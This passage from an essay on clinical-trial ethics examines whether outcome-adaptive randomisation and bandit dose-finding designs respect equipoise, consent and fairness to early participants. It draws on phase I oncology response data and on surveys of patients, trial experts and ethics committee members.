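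His defence has two weak points. First, in a real trial a computer calculates the odds from one statistical model, and nobody checks whether they match doctors' opinions. Second, Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, points out that if unequal odds are compatible with equipoise, it is not immediately obvious why investigators should keep changing them. London answers that changing them gives patients a better chance of getting the treatment that doctors will eventually recognise as best.

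Sim also notes that anyone who changes the odds of assignment because one treatment now seems worse has trouble explaining why any patient should still get it. The statistician Richard Royall drew the consistent conclusion that the next patient should be certain to get the treatment that now seems better, as under the greedy rule.

### The first patients in a dose escalation

Equipoise is much harder to apply when investigators give a drug to people for the first time. Freedman wrote about controlled trials and remarked that investigators often have to settle the dosage beforehand in uncontrolled ones. No doctors prescribe the drug yet, so there is no community of experts to disagree about its dose. Nobody thinks the starting dose is best for the first patient either, because investigators choose it to be safe and expect it to be weak.

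A low starting dose does partly serve the patient who gets it, since a higher one might be dangerous. But the cost is real. *Relationship Between Response and Dose in Published, Contemporary Phase I Oncology Trials* pools 93 trials of single drugs, published from 2015 to 2018, with 2,506 patients. It compares each patient's dose with the dose that the investigators finally recommended:

| Dose, as a share of the recommended dose | Patients | Patients whose tumours responded |
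|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 491 | 12% |
| 41% to 80% | 562 | 17% |
| 81% to 120% | 1,206 | 23% |
| More than 120% | 247 | 29% |

According to *Relationship Between Response and Dose in Published, Contemporary Phase I Oncology Trials*, patients on the lowest doses responded about half as often as those near the recommended dose. The gap depends on the type of drug. At the lowest doses, 21% of patients on small-molecule targeted drugs responded, compared with 5% on targeted antibodies. These comparisons were not randomised, and the groups may have had different cancers and drugs. The median trial had a response rate of 5%, so a few very effective drugs account for many of the responses.

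Equipoise between the doses can't justify enrolling the first patients, but comparing the trial with their alternatives might. Most of these patients have no standard treatment left, so the comparison depends on the benefits and risks of the trial as a whole.

### What participants in phase I cancer trials receive

The newest review, *Expansion cohorts in phase 1 oncology trials* (Colomina, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covered 479 phase I trials published from 2019 to 2023. All of them had expansion cohorts, which are extra groups of patients that investigators usually treat once dose escalation has identified a promising dose. On average, 20.2% of patients with solid tumours and 46.8% of those with blood cancers responded. These figures probably overstate the prospects of someone who joins at the first dose. Published trials may also be more successful than unpublished ones.

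Chihara, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Early drug development in solid tumours*, avoided the problem of unpublished trials by using patient records from 465 trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute between 2000 and 2019. Of the 13,847 patients, 0.7% died from the treatment and another 7.3% died during the trial from other causes. Response rates rose from 9.6% in 2000–05 to 18.0% in 2013–19, while deaths from treatment did not increase. The same programme's response rate was 4.2% in 1974–82 and 10.6% in 1991–2002, although those older figures include blood cancers.

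Response rates varied widely around the average. Combinations of drugs had a response rate of 15.8%, against 3.5% for single drugs. Rates improved in melanoma and in breast, kidney and bladder cancer, but stayed low in pancreatic and colon cancer. First-in-human trials were also underrepresented, so the 3.5% may be a better guide than the 18.0% for someone considering a new drug on its own.

These figures weaken the old view that phase I participants take on risk and get almost nothing. Naoko Takebe, one of the investigators, told the National Cancer Institute that people's perception of the benefit has not caught up with modern drug development. But a response means that the tumour shrank by a set amount or disappeared, not necessarily that the patient will live longer.

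### What participants believe about their treatment

Many participants believe that doctors choose their trial treatment to suit their individual needs, even after investigators have explained otherwise. Ethicists call this the therapeutic misconception. It undermines consent, because these participants have agreed to something different from what will happen.

In 2012 William Meurer, Roger Lewis and Berry argued that adaptive randomisation could help to "close the gap between what trial participants believe and what they experience", because people who join later are more likely to get the treatment that proves to be better.

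Sim replies that the therapeutic misconception is the belief that treatment in a trial is chosen to suit the individual. Adaptive randomisation raises the odds of getting whichever treatment has worked better on average, which doesn't fit the treatment to the person. It may even strengthen the misconception, since participants who hear that results influence the allocation may conclude that doctors are tailoring their treatment. Participants may also read too much into getting the favoured treatment when the evidence for it is still provisional.

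Sim is right about two-arm trials that adjust only for average results. The objection is weaker for designs that use patients' characteristics, such as I-SPY 2, which sets the odds of assignment separately for each tumour subtype. In a greedy dose-finding design, investigators choose the dose to benefit the next patient, as participants tend to believe, but they choose it for an average patient.

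Consent is also harder to obtain when the odds of being assigned to each treatment change during the trial. Sim thinks investigators should tell each new participant the current odds and update people who have already joined. But that would reveal which treatment is ahead. Participants on the other treatment might drop out or become discouraged, and blinding would be difficult to keep. *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* adds that consent forms must not suggest that an adaptive trial is more likely to benefit the participant directly. That advice is sound for a trial's first patients, who join before there are results to adapt to. It seems too strict for later patients in a trial with several arms, because simulations show that they are more likely to benefit.

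### More participants, and unequal odds

Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, call equal allocation the most efficient default. Critics therefore worry that an adaptive trial needs more participants to reach the same power. Sim adds that more participants may then get the worse treatment, even though they are a smaller share of the total.

The arithmetic supports only part of this. In the earlier 148-patient trial of treatments that work 30% and 50% of the time, an equal split gives 74 people the worse treatment. A fixed three-to-one split favouring the better treatment needs about 189 patients for the same power, but only 47 of them get the worse treatment. Unequal allocation alone therefore makes the trial larger without exposing more people to the worse treatment. Sim's concern applies when a design also has the problems seen earlier in simulated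 adaptive trials, such as sometimes favouring the worse treatment.

Saxman's other objection is that people who join early carry more of the risk than those who join late. With an equal split, everyone has a 50% chance of getting the better treatment. In an adaptive trial, the chance is about 50% for the first patients and might be 80% for the last. The first patients are no worse off than under an equal split, and they would not benefit if the last patients' chance were lowered to 50%.

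The complaint is stronger against designs that explore on purpose. In the earlier example with two patients left, the best strategy for the pair lowers the first patient's chance of success from 55% to 50% to raise the second patient's chance by slightly more. Berry accepts such differences between early and late patients and notes that it is always better to get a disease later.

Another defender of adaptive designs, Christopher Palmer, argued that medical progress means treating tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim answers that in ordinary practice nobody decides when a new treatment arrives, but investigators do decide how a trial distributes its benefits, so they need to justify their choice. Telling people the odds and letting them choose when to join would not solve this problem, because somebody has to go first and the sickest patients can't safely wait.

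### What patients and trial experts say they would accept

In the survey *The attitudes of 1066 patients with cancer* (2010), 91% agreed that doctors should ask patients to take part in medical research, and 73% said they would join a study comparing treatments, but only 55% would join if chance decided their treatment. According to *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials* (2026), this reluctance depends on the patient's other options. People with few treatments left will accept randomisation to get a new drug, while people with a good existing treatment tend to see it as a loss of care.

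Adaptive odds may make randomisation more acceptable. In one experiment, researchers described a hypothetical stroke trial to 418 emergency-department patients who were not having a stroke. Of those told about an adaptive version, 67% said they would join, compared with 55% of those told about the standard version. Most participants understood the design, which counts against the claim that changing odds are too complicated to explain. But they were calm and watching a video, so they were in a much better position to understand a trial than someone having a stroke.

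Legocki, Meurer and colleagues (2015) surveyed 53 trial experts for *Clinical trialist perspectives on the ethics of adaptive clinical trials*. Clinicians, consultant statisticians, officials and patient advocates mostly thought that adaptive trials probably or definitely had ethical advantages for patients. The five academic biostatisticians were more doubtful, answering from "possibly" to "probably not". The sample is small and not neutral, since all the respondents came from a project to design adaptive trials, and about ten were also investigators on it.

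Ethics committees may be harder to persuade. *Heterogeneous perception of the ethical legitimacy of unbalanced randomization* reports a survey of 148 committee members about trials that deliberately assign more patients to one arm. It classed 58 as sceptics, 46 as believers and 44 as accepting it in some circumstances. Their average score for whether unequal randomisation respects equipoise was 4.5 out of 10. London and Freedman would probably say that many members were thinking of theoretical equipoise.

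None of these surveys asked people with advanced cancer how much of their own chance of benefit they would give up to improve a dose recommendation. The bandit model requires an answer, or at least an assumption about it.

### What the bandit model assumes about people

A bandit model adds up patients' outcomes, so one person's loss can cancel another's gain. Sim, following Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz, distinguishes collective ethics, which seeks the largest total benefit for a group, from individual ethics, which seeks the most benefit for each person at the time of treatment. Regret is a total over the participants, so by this definition even the aim of treating them well belongs to collective ethics. The participants are a smaller group than future patients. Only a greedy design tries to do the best for each patient in turn, and its success depends on the model's estimates being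 right.

The model also has to represent each participant's interest as a number. In an MTD trial, regret counts the same loss for everyone given a dose other than the MTD, whether that dose was slightly too low or far too toxic. Patients may also value the same dose differently. A violinist with cancer might refuse a dose that often causes numb fingers, while another patient would accept it for a small extra chance of a response. Freedman similarly thought equipoise was hard to define when treatments differ in several ways at once. Some designs give toxicity and efficacy separate weights, but they usually apply the same weights to everyone in the trial.

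One response is to let patients choose. The philosopher Arthur Schafer argued that a patient's own values can restore equipoise when the doctor prefers one treatment. Freedman thought this might suit treatments whose side effects are known and different, but not trials that test efficacy or look for unknown side effects. By that reasoning, patient choice could work in a late comparison of two doses that have already passed a safety check. It would not help the first patients in a dose escalation, because the effects of the doses are not yet known.

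The regret calculation leaves out consent. Regret is the same whether a participant knowingly accepted a lower chance of getting the best dose or believed that the doctor had picked the dose for them, though most people would see a large moral difference between the two.

Freedman thought that a doctor who offers a treatment he or she judges inferior violates competent medical practice, even if the patient would consent. He also doubted that enough very ill people would volunteer on those terms. The statistician Paul Meier, whom he was answering, thought most people would give up a modest expected gain to help others learn something of value. The disagreement matters less when the loss is small and the investigators disclose it. In the Thompson sampling example, they could tell the next patient that the trial's rule gives a 36% chance of the right dose, compared with 46% for the dose that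 now looks best.

London accepts that research may depend on altruism, but argues that investigators should not ask for more altruism than necessary. Plain Thompson sampling fails this test in the simulated 36-patient trials of Aziz and colleagues, because it lowered participants' chance of getting the right dose without benefiting later patients.
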